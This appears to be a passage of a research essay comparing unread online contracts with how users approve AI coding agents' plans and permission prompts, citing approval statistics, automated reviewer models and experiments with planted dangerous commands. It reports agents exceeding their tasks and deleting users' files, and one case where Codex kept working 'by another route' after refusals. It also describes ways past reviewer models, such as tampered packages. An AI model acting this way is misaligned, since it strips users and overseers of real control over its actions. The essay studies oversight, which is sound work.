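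Several of these are poor reasons for skipping a plan. The user normally has a choice, since she can strike out a step. No court will review the plan before it runs. Many students thought the iTunes terms were irrelevant to them, but the plan is relevant to the user because she asked for the job. The belief that all plans are much the same is more of a problem, because it becomes more plausible with every uneventful approval. Trust in a reputable company grows in the same way. A good developer has good reason to build an agent that plans well, which should lower *p*, but the developer doesn't know about the shop's five-year warranties.

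Some scholars doubt that people weigh the time and effort of reading against its benefits. Plaut and Bartlett quote one, Omri Ben-Shahar, who called not reading "an implicit surrender to cognitive limitations". If that were the main cause, people who enjoy hard thinking should read more of these agreements than others. Plaut and Bartlett measured this trait in their students and concluded that the results count against the explanation. The students did spend longer on the terms when a note gave them reason to expect something new.

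But people who answer a consent dialog in under eight seconds can't have weighed much. They may have decided years ago that such texts aren't worth reading and acted on that ever since. In that case the formula is more useful for working out when reading would be worthwhile than for predicting when people will read. A user could carry the habit of not reading over to agents' plans, where the same judgement might be wrong.

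### Can a few readers protect everyone?

It may not matter if most people skip the contract, as long as a few read it. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde proposed this theory of the informed minority in 1983. Companies in a competitive market want the business of customers who compare terms. If a company can't tell those customers from the rest, it has to offer good terms to everyone.

The theory works only if enough customers read the contract. Suppose a seller makes $20 from each customer and could make another $2 by adding a harsh clause, but every customer who reads the clause would leave. The clause loses money if more than one customer in eleven reads it. If two in a thousand do, the upper end of what Bakos and colleagues observed among software shoppers, the seller profits from any harsh clause worth more than about four cents a customer.

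Bakos and colleagues call this theory a cornerstone of the economic approach to standard contracts, and note that opponents of regulation often cite it. They conclude that online shoppers can get to the terms with very little effort, and that the obstacle is reading and understanding them. If so, making terms easier to find won't produce the informed minority the theory depends on.

A reasonable defence of the theory is that the readers who matter need not be customers at the checkout. Plaut and Bartlett describe a change to Facebook's terms that let the company keep its rights over content even after a user deleted it. Users seem not to have noticed until a consumer blog publicised the change. More than 38,000 of them then joined a protest group, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation. Ayres and Schwartz give a similar example, in which the license for Apple's program for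 writing electronic books required authors to sell the results through Apple. After a public controversy, Apple narrowed the clause to books in its own iBooks format. Ayres and Schwartz consider this a small concession, because Apple's store sold books only in that format.

One careful reader with an audience can therefore protect other customers in a way that a thousand silent readers can't, though it helps if the company is famous and the clause is easy to explain. Ayres and Schwartz also mention Gamestation, a retailer that added a joke clause to its British terms on April Fools' Day 2010 claiming its customers' immortal souls. More than 7,000 people bought something that day, and nobody noticed. Journalists had little time to find the clause because the joke lasted only a day, but those customers had no informed minority to protect them.

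No blogger will publicise step eight before the shop owner's agent starts work. But the agent may have thousands of other users, and some of them will edit their plans. Suppose 10,000 people receive plans that delete inactive customers, 1% of them read carefully, and half of those strike out the deletion. The developer then has 50 similar corrections, which are probably enough to reveal a bad tendency in the agent. An improved version would help the 9,900 people who didn't read.

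This version of the informed minority works even if nobody leaves for a competitor, but it requires the developer to collect the corrections and act on them, which raises privacy questions. It also works only for mistakes that recur. For example, an agent may generally stop deleting inactive customers and still lack information about which of this shop's customers hold warranties.

### Blanket assent

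In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that someone who signs a standard form specifically agrees only to the few terms the parties have bargained over and to the general type of transaction. She gives a "blanket assent" to whatever else the seller has put in the form, as long as those terms are not unreasonable or indecent and don't undermine the ordinary meaning of what the parties bargained over.

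Llewellyn's account is attractive because it describes what people do. Someone who buys a gym package has thought about the price and the number of classes, and assumes that the rest is normal. The account also limits what a company can gain by hiding a clause. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which terms are unreasonable, and opinions differ. Some scholars whom Plaut and Bartlett cite would rather presume certain kinds of clause unenforceable, while others would rather have judges review how fair the terms are.

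The idea suits plans quite well. The shop owner has told the agent she wants a tidy list and a renewal offer. Her approval of the unread plan would cover the backup and the postcodes, because anyone would expect those steps. It probably wouldn't cover deleting customers, since tidying a list doesn't normally involve that. An agent built on this principle would treat a quick click as permission for the ordinary steps and ask separately about the others.

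However, courts apply a test like Llewellyn's after something has gone wrong, when they can still refuse to enforce the clause. An agent would have to apply it before acting and decide for itself what the user would find unreasonable. If it decides wrongly, nobody can cancel the step it took in the same way.

### The duty to read, and its limits

The law has generally been tougher on people who sign without reading. Under the "duty to read", a person who had the opportunity to read a contract is bound by it. Ayres and Schwartz trace the rule through more than 150 years of cases. In *Lewis v. Great Western Railway* (1860), an English court thought it would be "absurd" to release a man from a document he had filled in and signed. The United States Supreme Court took the same view in 1875 of a man who had not read his contract. American courts have even applied the rule to people who couldn't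 read.

Ayres and Schwartz compare the duty to read with the rule in injury law that someone who knowingly takes a risk must bear the consequences. Supporters defend the duty as efficient and fair. If people could escape a contract by saying they hadn't read it, nobody could rely on a signature, and those who had read their contracts would be worse off than those who hadn't.

The duty has several limits besides fraud:

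- **Notice.** This was the problem with ClassPass's screens. In 2001 a federal court also refused to enforce a Netscape software license, because users could get the program without taking any step to accept it.
- **Unconscionability.** Courts can refuse to enforce a contract that is grossly unfair, taking into account how the company presented it, including tiny print and convoluted wording. Plaut and Bartlett note that the formal requirements are demanding and that such challenges rarely succeed.
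- **Special wording.** Some rights are so important that a general signature can't give them away. In North Dakota, a borrower who waives the legal protection of her home has to sign and date a conspicuous statement to that effect.
- **Consent to data use.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a request for consent to be in clear language and separate from other matters, and the company has to be able to prove that the person agreed. Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit* summarises what this means for cookies in Austria: continuing to browse doesn't count as consent, boxes may not come ticked in advance, and refusing must be as easy as accepting.

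The European standard goes further than a duty to read, but it can't make anyone read. Its requirement that consent be informed mainly concerns what the company tells people, so a visitor who accepts a clear and honest notice in two seconds has normally given valid consent.

A strict duty to read plans would leave the shop owner with the loss from step eight. There is a case for this, since she knew about the warranties and the agent didn't. But in the third row of the first table, reading isn't worth it for her even though she already bears the whole loss, so holding her responsible wouldn't prevent the mistake. The developer might be able to prevent it cheaply, for example by keeping deleted records for a month. Another option, suggested by North Dakota's rule, is that a general approval could cover ordinary steps, while permanent deletion would require a separate confirmation that described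 it in plain words.

### The case against more disclosure

When people don't understand what they have agreed to, lawmakers usually require companies to tell them more. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider survey disclosure rules in fields from lending to medicine and argue that the method fails so regularly that lawmakers should stop relying on it. Most people don't want to become experts on every contract they sign, and would rather have advice than data. A complete disclosure is too much to absorb. Even a short, clear one competes with all the others a person receives, and its author seldom considers those. Lawmakers keep adding more because a new disclosure seems cheap and offends almost nobody.

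Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, makes the related argument in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even a well-informed and rational person couldn't protect her privacy through individual choices. Too many organisations hold data about her. Pieces of information that are harmless separately can reveal a good deal in combination, and when she agrees, she can't know what someone will later combine or how it might hurt her. The dilemma in the title arises because Solove is also reluctant to let the law decide for her, since people have different preferences and some benefit from sharing their data.

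Much of this applies to agents. A permission prompt competes for the user's attention with every other prompt that day, so each warning a developer adds makes the existing ones less effective. Solove's point about combination applies to actions as well as data, as with the customer list and the email to a stranger. But an agent's job usually ends the same day, while someone who hands over her data may have to guess what companies will do with it over the following decades.

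Disclosing what ordinary people won't read still has some value. The consumer blog could expose Facebook's change only because Facebook had published its terms. Similarly, a detailed plan that the shop owner approves unread will help her find out later why a customer's record is missing. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is strongest against disclosures meant to improve the reader's immediate decision, which is the purpose of plan approval as a safety measure.

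### Warning people only about surprises

Ayres and Schwartz accept that hardly anyone will read a whole contract, but they still want to inform customers. Customers learn about deals from friends, reviews and experience, so they already know many of the terms. A car buyer knows that the warranty will run out and that repairs have to go through an authorised dealer, but she may not know that her loan has a penalty for early repayment. Ayres and Schwartz would reserve warnings for cases of "term optimism", where customers expect better terms than they get.

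A company would regularly survey its customers about what they think the contract contains. Terms at least as good as the median customer expects would be enforceable even if the company buried them in the text. Worse terms would be enforceable only if they appeared in a warning box with a standard border designed by the government. The company would have to list these terms in order of importance to customers. It couldn't put expected terms in the box, because a cautious company would otherwise warn about everything and customers would soon stop reading the warnings.

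This would use people's attention much better than a 2,500-word policy. One drawback is that it relies on the median, so if 55% of customers expect a clause and 45% are badly mistaken about it, the company doesn't have to warn anyone. The surveys would also cost money, although a company with millions of customers could spread the expense.

For a plan, the equivalent would be a box above the twelve steps listing only those the user wouldn't expect. That could save the shop owner most of her reading and draw her attention to step eight. But a plan is written for one person, so there is no median customer whose expectations could determine what goes in the box. For common types of step, a developer could ask a sample of users what they would expect, such as whether an agent told to tidy a list would delete anything. For more personal steps, the agent would have to use the user's request and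 earlier decisions to predict what will surprise her.

Here the agent's errors in planning and in flagging are likely to overlap. If it had realised that the owner wanted to keep her inactive customers, it probably wouldn't have proposed deleting them. A second model, or a fixed rule that flags all deletions, might do better because it wouldn't share the first model's reasoning. A fixed rule would also flag many deletions the user wanted.

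### Europe's attempts to reduce consent requests

The European Union is trying to reduce how often websites ask people for consent, but none of the proposals is law yet. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. It aimed to reduce what Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* calls "cookie consent fatigue". Users could set their preference once in their browser. Browser makers would have to provide the setting, and websites would have to accept the preference it sends.

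The member states' governments adopted their position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026 and removed the browser setting. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that they want fewer cookie banners, but not too few. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council's text has a closed list of six purposes for which cookies need no consent, including measuring advertisements matched to the page a visitor is reading. Visitors could refuse other cookies with one click or something equally simple. A website would then have to wait at least four months before asking again, whereas the Commission had wanted six, as Kosmo notes.

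Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem*, argues for keeping the browser setting. He says governments feared that news companies would lose advertising income, and that Google had encouraged this fear. He answers that twelve American states require companies to respect the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell or share a user's data, and online advertising there has not collapsed. Kollnig acknowledges that the comparison isn't exact, because the American signal covers only selling and sharing. His argument fits the finding by Farronato and colleagues that even people with varied preferences would gain from a single setting.

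The European Parliament must adopt its position before negotiations can begin. Its members had proposed 1,840 amendments by August, according to Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*, and the lead negotiators wanted committee votes before February 2027. If the Council's version becomes law, people will see fewer banners, mainly because some cookies will no longer require one. But someone who refuses tracking on a site she visits all year could still get the same question three times.

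The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a consumer law proposed on 11 November 2026, would ban a range of manipulative designs and set rules for businesses that use AI agents to conclude contracts. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), when a consumer first uses such an agent, the business would have to ask whether she wants to confirm every contract, accept the ones the agent selects, or confirm only some types, based on criteria such as a maximum price. She could change her answer at any time. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that neither the Parliament nor the Council has taken a position on the proposal.

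The third option is a sensible use of the formula, since a price limit saves the user's attention for purchases with a higher *L*. Price is an imperfect guide, though, because a £5 trial that renews every month may cost more than a £40 pair of shoes. The user is also asked at first use, when she knows least about how often the agent makes mistakes, and on a set-up screen, where people are used to clicking "Continue". A careless answer could cover hundreds of later purchases. The rule also wouldn't help the shop owner, who isn't acting as a consumer and whose agent isn't buying anything.

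### Contracts and plans compared

The next table compares a typical online contract with a typical plan for an agent.

| Feature | Online contract | Agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts it | The company's lawyers, to protect the company | The agent, to do a job the user asked for |
| Can the user edit it? | Almost never | Usually, one step at a time |
| Is it the same for everyone? | Yes, apart from regional versions | No, each plan depends on the request and the user's data |
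| How soon does harm appear? | Often only in a dispute, and for most people never | Sometimes within minutes, sometimes after months |
| Can the user undo it? | She may be able to leave, and a court may strike out a clause | Depends on the step: she can restore a backup but not recall an email |
| Who else protects her? | Courts, regulators, journalists, consumer groups and sometimes competitors | Any safeguards in the agent or the user's own systems |

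The first two rows favour plans. A company may profit from a harsh clause that it paid a lawyer to write. The agent gains nothing from deleting customers, so a bad step is more likely to be a mistake than a trap, unless the developer has a commercial interest in the outcome or an outsider has hidden instructions in something the agent reads. The agent also works towards roughly the result the user wants. Finding a bad step is useful because she can edit the plan, whereas someone who finds a bad clause often can't do anything about it. *q* in the formula should therefore be higher for plans.

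Some people are also likely to stay interested in plans for reasons other than risk. A user may read a plan to see whether the agent has understood her, or to learn how it will do the job. People rarely have such reasons to read a contract. A slightly wrong plan can waste an hour of work, so reading it can benefit her even if no step is dangerous.

Quick feedback can make users more careful, but it can also mislead them. If an agent writes a program that doesn't run, the user finds out the same afternoon and reads the next plan more carefully. If the agent deletes a record she won't need until spring, she doesn't find out for months. Users who mostly see the first kind of mistake may come to believe that they would notice any mistake, the same assumption that made 300 uneventful approvals look reassuring.

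The strongest argument for worrying more about plans than about contracts is that each plan is unique, so nobody has checked the shop owner's plan before it reaches her. Someone who skips reading a contract benefits from other people's work. By the time she signs up, a court may have struck out the worst clause, a regulator may have complained about another, and thousands of earlier customers may have found the rest tolerable. The customer in the ClassPass case didn't need to have read the arbitration clause for the judges to free her from it. With a well-known company, it is often reasonable to assume that somebody has checked the terms.

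This argument has limits, because most steps in a plan are common, and developers can test how an agent makes backups or merges duplicates thousands of times before anyone relies on it. They can also forbid whole classes of action, or make them reversible, without knowing what any particular plan will contain. But they can't test in advance whether a normally harmless step is wrong for this user's records. Checking that requires knowledge that perhaps only she has, so she would be using her three minutes well if she read only the steps that depend on it.

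## Records of how users approve the actions and plans of deployed agents

Logs from working agents could help show whether users give plans enough attention. Most published figures concern Claude Code. By default, Claude Code originally required users to approve every file edit and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is a typed instruction that can do almost anything the user could do on her computer.

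### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), an engineering post from March, reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's August post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports a figure of 97%. It also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, but only 3% of single requests.

The share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3% in about five months. Approval fatigue could explain this fall, and Anthropic says its users suffer from it. But Anthropic also released new models in between, so the agent may have made fewer bad requests. The people answering the prompts may also have changed, because the product was growing quickly and some users had stopped seeing prompts. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted either figure, so the two may not be comparable. Following the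 same users over several months would be a better test of fatigue.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Even a steady 97% approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading, because if one request in 100 deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. The next table shows four imaginary users who each answer 1,000 requests, ten of which they should refuse.

| User | Bad requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
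|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Reads carefully and refuses when in doubt | 9 | 21 | 97% |
| Refuses only when she dislikes the agent's coding style | 0 | 30 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The second and third users have the same approval rate, but one stops nine bad requests and the other stops none. Researchers can tell them apart only if they know which requests were bad, as they do when they plant the bad requests themselves. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers refused a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. That result is therefore much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure.

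Figures from OpenAI give some idea of how often requests deserve refusal. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an AI model that reviews requests from Codex, the company's coding agent. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. The other 720 needed review, and the reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven.

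That is also an approval rate of 99%, and boredom can't explain it because the reviewer is a model. The model does make mistakes. It caught only about 90% of the overreach in a synthetic test, and some of the seven denials may have been wrong. But if about 1% of the requests that leave Codex's sandbox are bad, the share in Claude Code was probably lower, because its prompts also covered ordinary edits that Codex would have made without asking.

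Most of the refusals in Claude Code probably didn't stop anything dangerous. Users may have wanted the work done another way. If so, the refusal rate could fall from 7% to 3% while users caught just as many dangerous requests.

### What a rejected plan means

The 39% rejection rate is the best sign so far that users treat plans differently from license agreements, because people who approve plans by reflex don't turn down that many. It also fits the earlier argument that reading is more useful when the reader can change the text.

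However, a user who rejects a plan may only be asking for a better one. A Claude Code user who wants one more test added can choose "No, keep planning" and ask for it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counts this as a rejection, but it is the obvious way to turn a plan down. Someone who rejects the first draft of every plan and accepts the second has a rejection rate of 50%, even though all her jobs go ahead. If every draft has a 39% chance of rejection, the average job needs about 1.6 drafts.

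Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used a model to sort 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. "Too much" may include some overreach, but people mostly seem to interrupt to get the job done properly, and they may reject plans for the same reason.

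A rejection also doesn't mean that the user read the whole plan. The shop owner might reject the first draft because step eleven offers the wrong discount, then approve the second after checking only that step, even though step eight still deletes her warranty holders' records. Based on the log, she would appear to review her plans carefully.

Users who ask for a plan may also be more careful than most, or have a harder task. Even so, the gap between 39% and 3% is so large that people probably give plans more thought than prompts. The gap doesn't show how often they would catch a harmful step.

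### Users who stop answering prompts

An approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. According to the August post, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. The 62% includes anyone who had ever done either, so someone who once silenced a harmless command may count the same as someone who never sees a prompt.

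By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule in their settings files allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general tool such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same thing, since a Python program can delete files. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

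OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python". Their favourite discovery was a rule that always allowed Codex to start another session with its checks switched off.

Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approval prompts. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, also says the figures are more nuanced than "nobody reviews anything".

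That is a fair reading, though some of the rise in interruptions may have a simpler cause. Users who approve every step can object by refusing the next one, while users who have switched off the prompts have to interrupt. So experienced users may object no more often than beginners. Interrupting works best when a job goes wrong slowly. Half of the turns last about 45 seconds or more, which is long enough to notice that the agent is working on the wrong file, but a deletion can finish before anyone reacts.

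### What practitioners say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115 practitioners recruited more widely. The survey's questions about permission requests were answered by 107 people, who could choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

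These figures probably overstate how carefully respondents read, as surveys about privacy policies do. In answer to another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so quite a few must consider themselves attentive without reading carefully. The sample came from professional contacts and online communities, so it may overrepresent people with strong opinions about permissions.

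About three-quarters of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only if users look at a request long enough to see what kind it is. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, said, "I'm not going to read anything."

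The researchers warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Some proposed systems learn from a user's past decisions and then decide for her. If she hurried through approvals for a week, such a system could keep approving similar actions without asking her.

A refusal may not determine what an agent does either. After one interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route complied with the earlier refusals. In a log of the session, the user would still appear to have exercised control.

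### Reports of damaged files

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described either demonstrated attacks or flaws with no demonstrated effect. The researchers excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

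User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. The researchers attributed the problem to automatic approval, where the agent acts without asking, in 80 reports and to uninformative prompts in 31. At least six reports involved both. An uninformative prompt might ask to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, and a careful reader would probably approve it too. The 105 reports are therefore not a count of people who approved a bad command without reading it.

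Automatic approval sometimes began with a reasonable decision. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, switched off its deletion protection so that it could clear out duplicate files. The user meant to allow deletions only for that job, but the protection stayed off during the next one, and the agent deleted 90% of the project.

The model contributed to 168 of the reports and the software around it to 218, and many reports had more than one cause. User review was the least common of the three causes. But these numbers don't measure how well user review works, because people rarely post about a bad command they refused. Damage that nobody notices is also missing from public reports, unless a security researcher finds it. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, which is probably higher than the true share.

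Of the reports that recorded whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. The month's delay before permanent deletion suggested earlier for the shop owner's records would have helped in some of these cases, though not with leaked passwords.

### A second model as the reviewer

Both companies responded to these habits by asking people for approval less often. One method is a sandbox, which cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Another is to have a second AI model do the review, as in Claude Code's auto mode, which customers could turn on from March 2026.

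Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

1. Claude Code reads files, and edits those inside the project folder, without any review.
2. Most other actions go to a reviewing model, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks anything doubtful. At this stage it blocks 8.5% of harmless actions.
3. The model examines the blocked actions again, this time reasoning about each one, which brings the share of harmless actions blocked down to 0.4%.
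4. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

In a test on 52 real cases of overreach, the reviewing model missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, it mistook "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) for permission to overwrite the project's history. The shop owner's request to tidy her customer list could cause the same mistake.

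The March post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. By the test's figures, a person who catches more than 83% of overreach outperforms the reviewing model. The August post argues that auto mode is safer than a typical user clicking through prompts. The two claims are compatible because few users review that carefully.

Anthropic published the 97% figure while arguing for automated review, so it had a reason to choose figures that make human review look weak. It also sells the agent, and the post promotes longer unattended work as a benefit. These interests are a reason to look closely at comparisons that depend on the company's choices, though they don't make the figures wrong.

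One such comparison covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode and may have done so according to the job. The gap would also exaggerate auto mode's benefit if the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions for smaller problems.

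Whether auto mode increases or reduces review depends on what it replaces. It ignores rules that allow any Python program to run, so the many users who had written such rules get more review than before. So do users who had been starting sessions with all checks off. Users who read approval requests carefully have the most to lose if they accept auto mode only because it is the new default.

Willison (2026), an independent software developer, objects that review by a model still depends on judgement. He would trust a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections "a whole lot more". He points out that auto mode lets the agent install a project's listed software packages, so an attacker could get past it by tampering with one of them. His criticism of the remedy does not affect whether the usage figures are accurate.

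Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, as Hall (2026) confirmed that day in *PSA*. It remained optional for large companies at first. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the same three plans from the following week. The published evidence for the change concerns coding, where users often know what a command does and can restore an earlier version of a file. People who use the other apps for email or business records may not know what an action does or be able to undo it.

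### What remains for the user to approve

Users see very few prompts under automated review. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, a person answering every request would have made 720 decisions. The reviewing model denied seven actions. Codex found a safer alternative for four of them and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

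These remaining prompts are unusual because another reviewer has already objected. We can learn little from a 97% approval rate when bad requests are rare, but the same rate would be alarming if half of these prompts deserved refusal. The research on browser warnings suggests that people will take rare prompts more seriously. But a user who has been away for an hour may not remember what the agent was doing, and after three blocks she may be impatient for it to continue.

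Both companies limit what an override can do. According to OpenAI's manual page *Auto-review*, a Codex user can approve one retry of the exact action that the model denied, but the retry still goes through review. In auto mode, Claude Code is meant never to send private code or passwords outside the company. To send them, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review changes to important live systems.

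When users don't approve each action, they make their decisions at the beginning and end of the job. At the self-driving company Nuro, for example, agents work overnight and engineers review the finished changes in the morning. Zhong and colleagues designed a file system for this kind of review that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and asks separately before the agent opens sensitive files. In 11 tests with hidden side effects, the agents found and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still have rejected the harmful changes, but she would first have had to spot them in what may be a long list of altered files.

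The shop owner still writes the request at the start of the job and may approve a plan. Automated review could make that approval more important. OpenAI's reviewing model allows some risky actions if the user has explicitly asked for them, and an approved plan could easily count as asking. Such a reviewer might block the deletion of her inactive customers if she had only asked for a tidy list. But if she has approved a plan with the deletion as step eight, her approval is grounds for allowing it, even if she never read that step.

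## Experiments on approving an agent's actions one at a time

Approval logs don't identify the bad requests, so researchers have planted bad requests of their own. In one of the two main experiments on permission prompts, people refused about one in seven dangerous requests, and in the other they refused well over half of the requests that went beyond the task.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

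Anthropic described the larger experiment in its August 2026 post on auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about how they answered the prompts.

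Only 143 of them refused the command, or 13.6%. The model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tester and the model together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands the model blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116 instead of six. Presumably some commands looked more innocent than others, which made them harder for both people and the model to catch.

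### How much of this was fatigue?

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The drop is similar in size to the one Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found with repeated dialogs.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and don't show how anyone's attention declined. People who click through prompts quickly may also reach their fiftieth sooner. Anthropic doesn't report the size of the late group or how it decided when the command would appear. If the rate never exceeded 17% at any stage, the overall rate of 13.6% means the late group had at most about 300 people, so its 5% would represent 15 refusals or fewer.

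Fatigue within the session also explains only a small part of the result. If everyone had been as alert as the early group, 179 testers would have refused the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. The testers may have picked up the habit of approving commands in their ordinary work, or not understood this one, or assumed that nothing in a test could hurt them.

The true detection rate may be lower, because people also refuse some harmless prompts. The post doesn't give the testers' refusal rate for harmless prompts. If it was 3%, as in ordinary use of Claude Code, the formula from the kidney-clause experiment implies that about 11% overall, and about 2% after 50 prompts, refused because they had noticed the danger.

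### A test environment and an interested company

The testers weren't protecting their own code. Commands couldn't do real harm in an environment built for a study, and the testers could reasonably have assumed this. The NameDrop experiments had the same weakness, since participants trusted the university. But people who know they are being evaluated are often more careful than usual, so it isn't obvious that the setting made the testers look less careful than they normally are.

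A survey suggests that having real work at stake isn't enough to make people careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. About half worked on proprietary or confidential code, but 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review, including 21% who did so for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files.

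Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more requests, but Wu and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

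These answers are self-reported and come from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. Approving a routine action without close review can also be sensible. But the answers make it hard to dismiss the testers' behaviour as an effect of the laboratory setting.

Anthropic commissioned the study, so its commercial interest matters here too. It hasn't published the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The post calls the participants "paid professional testers", while the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers". The difference matters because a developer should recognise a destructive command, but someone who tests software for a living might not. Even if the true detection rate were three times what the study found, about six in ten people would still approve the command.

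### Three ways of asking

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry and so were more like the shop owner. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, which included email and calendar tasks, then a trip to the airport, then some tidying up in the evening. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Every prompt described the action in a short plain sentence.

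Participants used one of three permission designs:

- **Asked about everything.** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Screened by a model.** A model had decided beforehand which actions clearly fitted the task. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

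| | Asked about everything | Screened by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when a prompt concerned overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Share of all overreach that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

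People who wrote their own rules got the least protection, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "Ask me first" instead of deciding in advance. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

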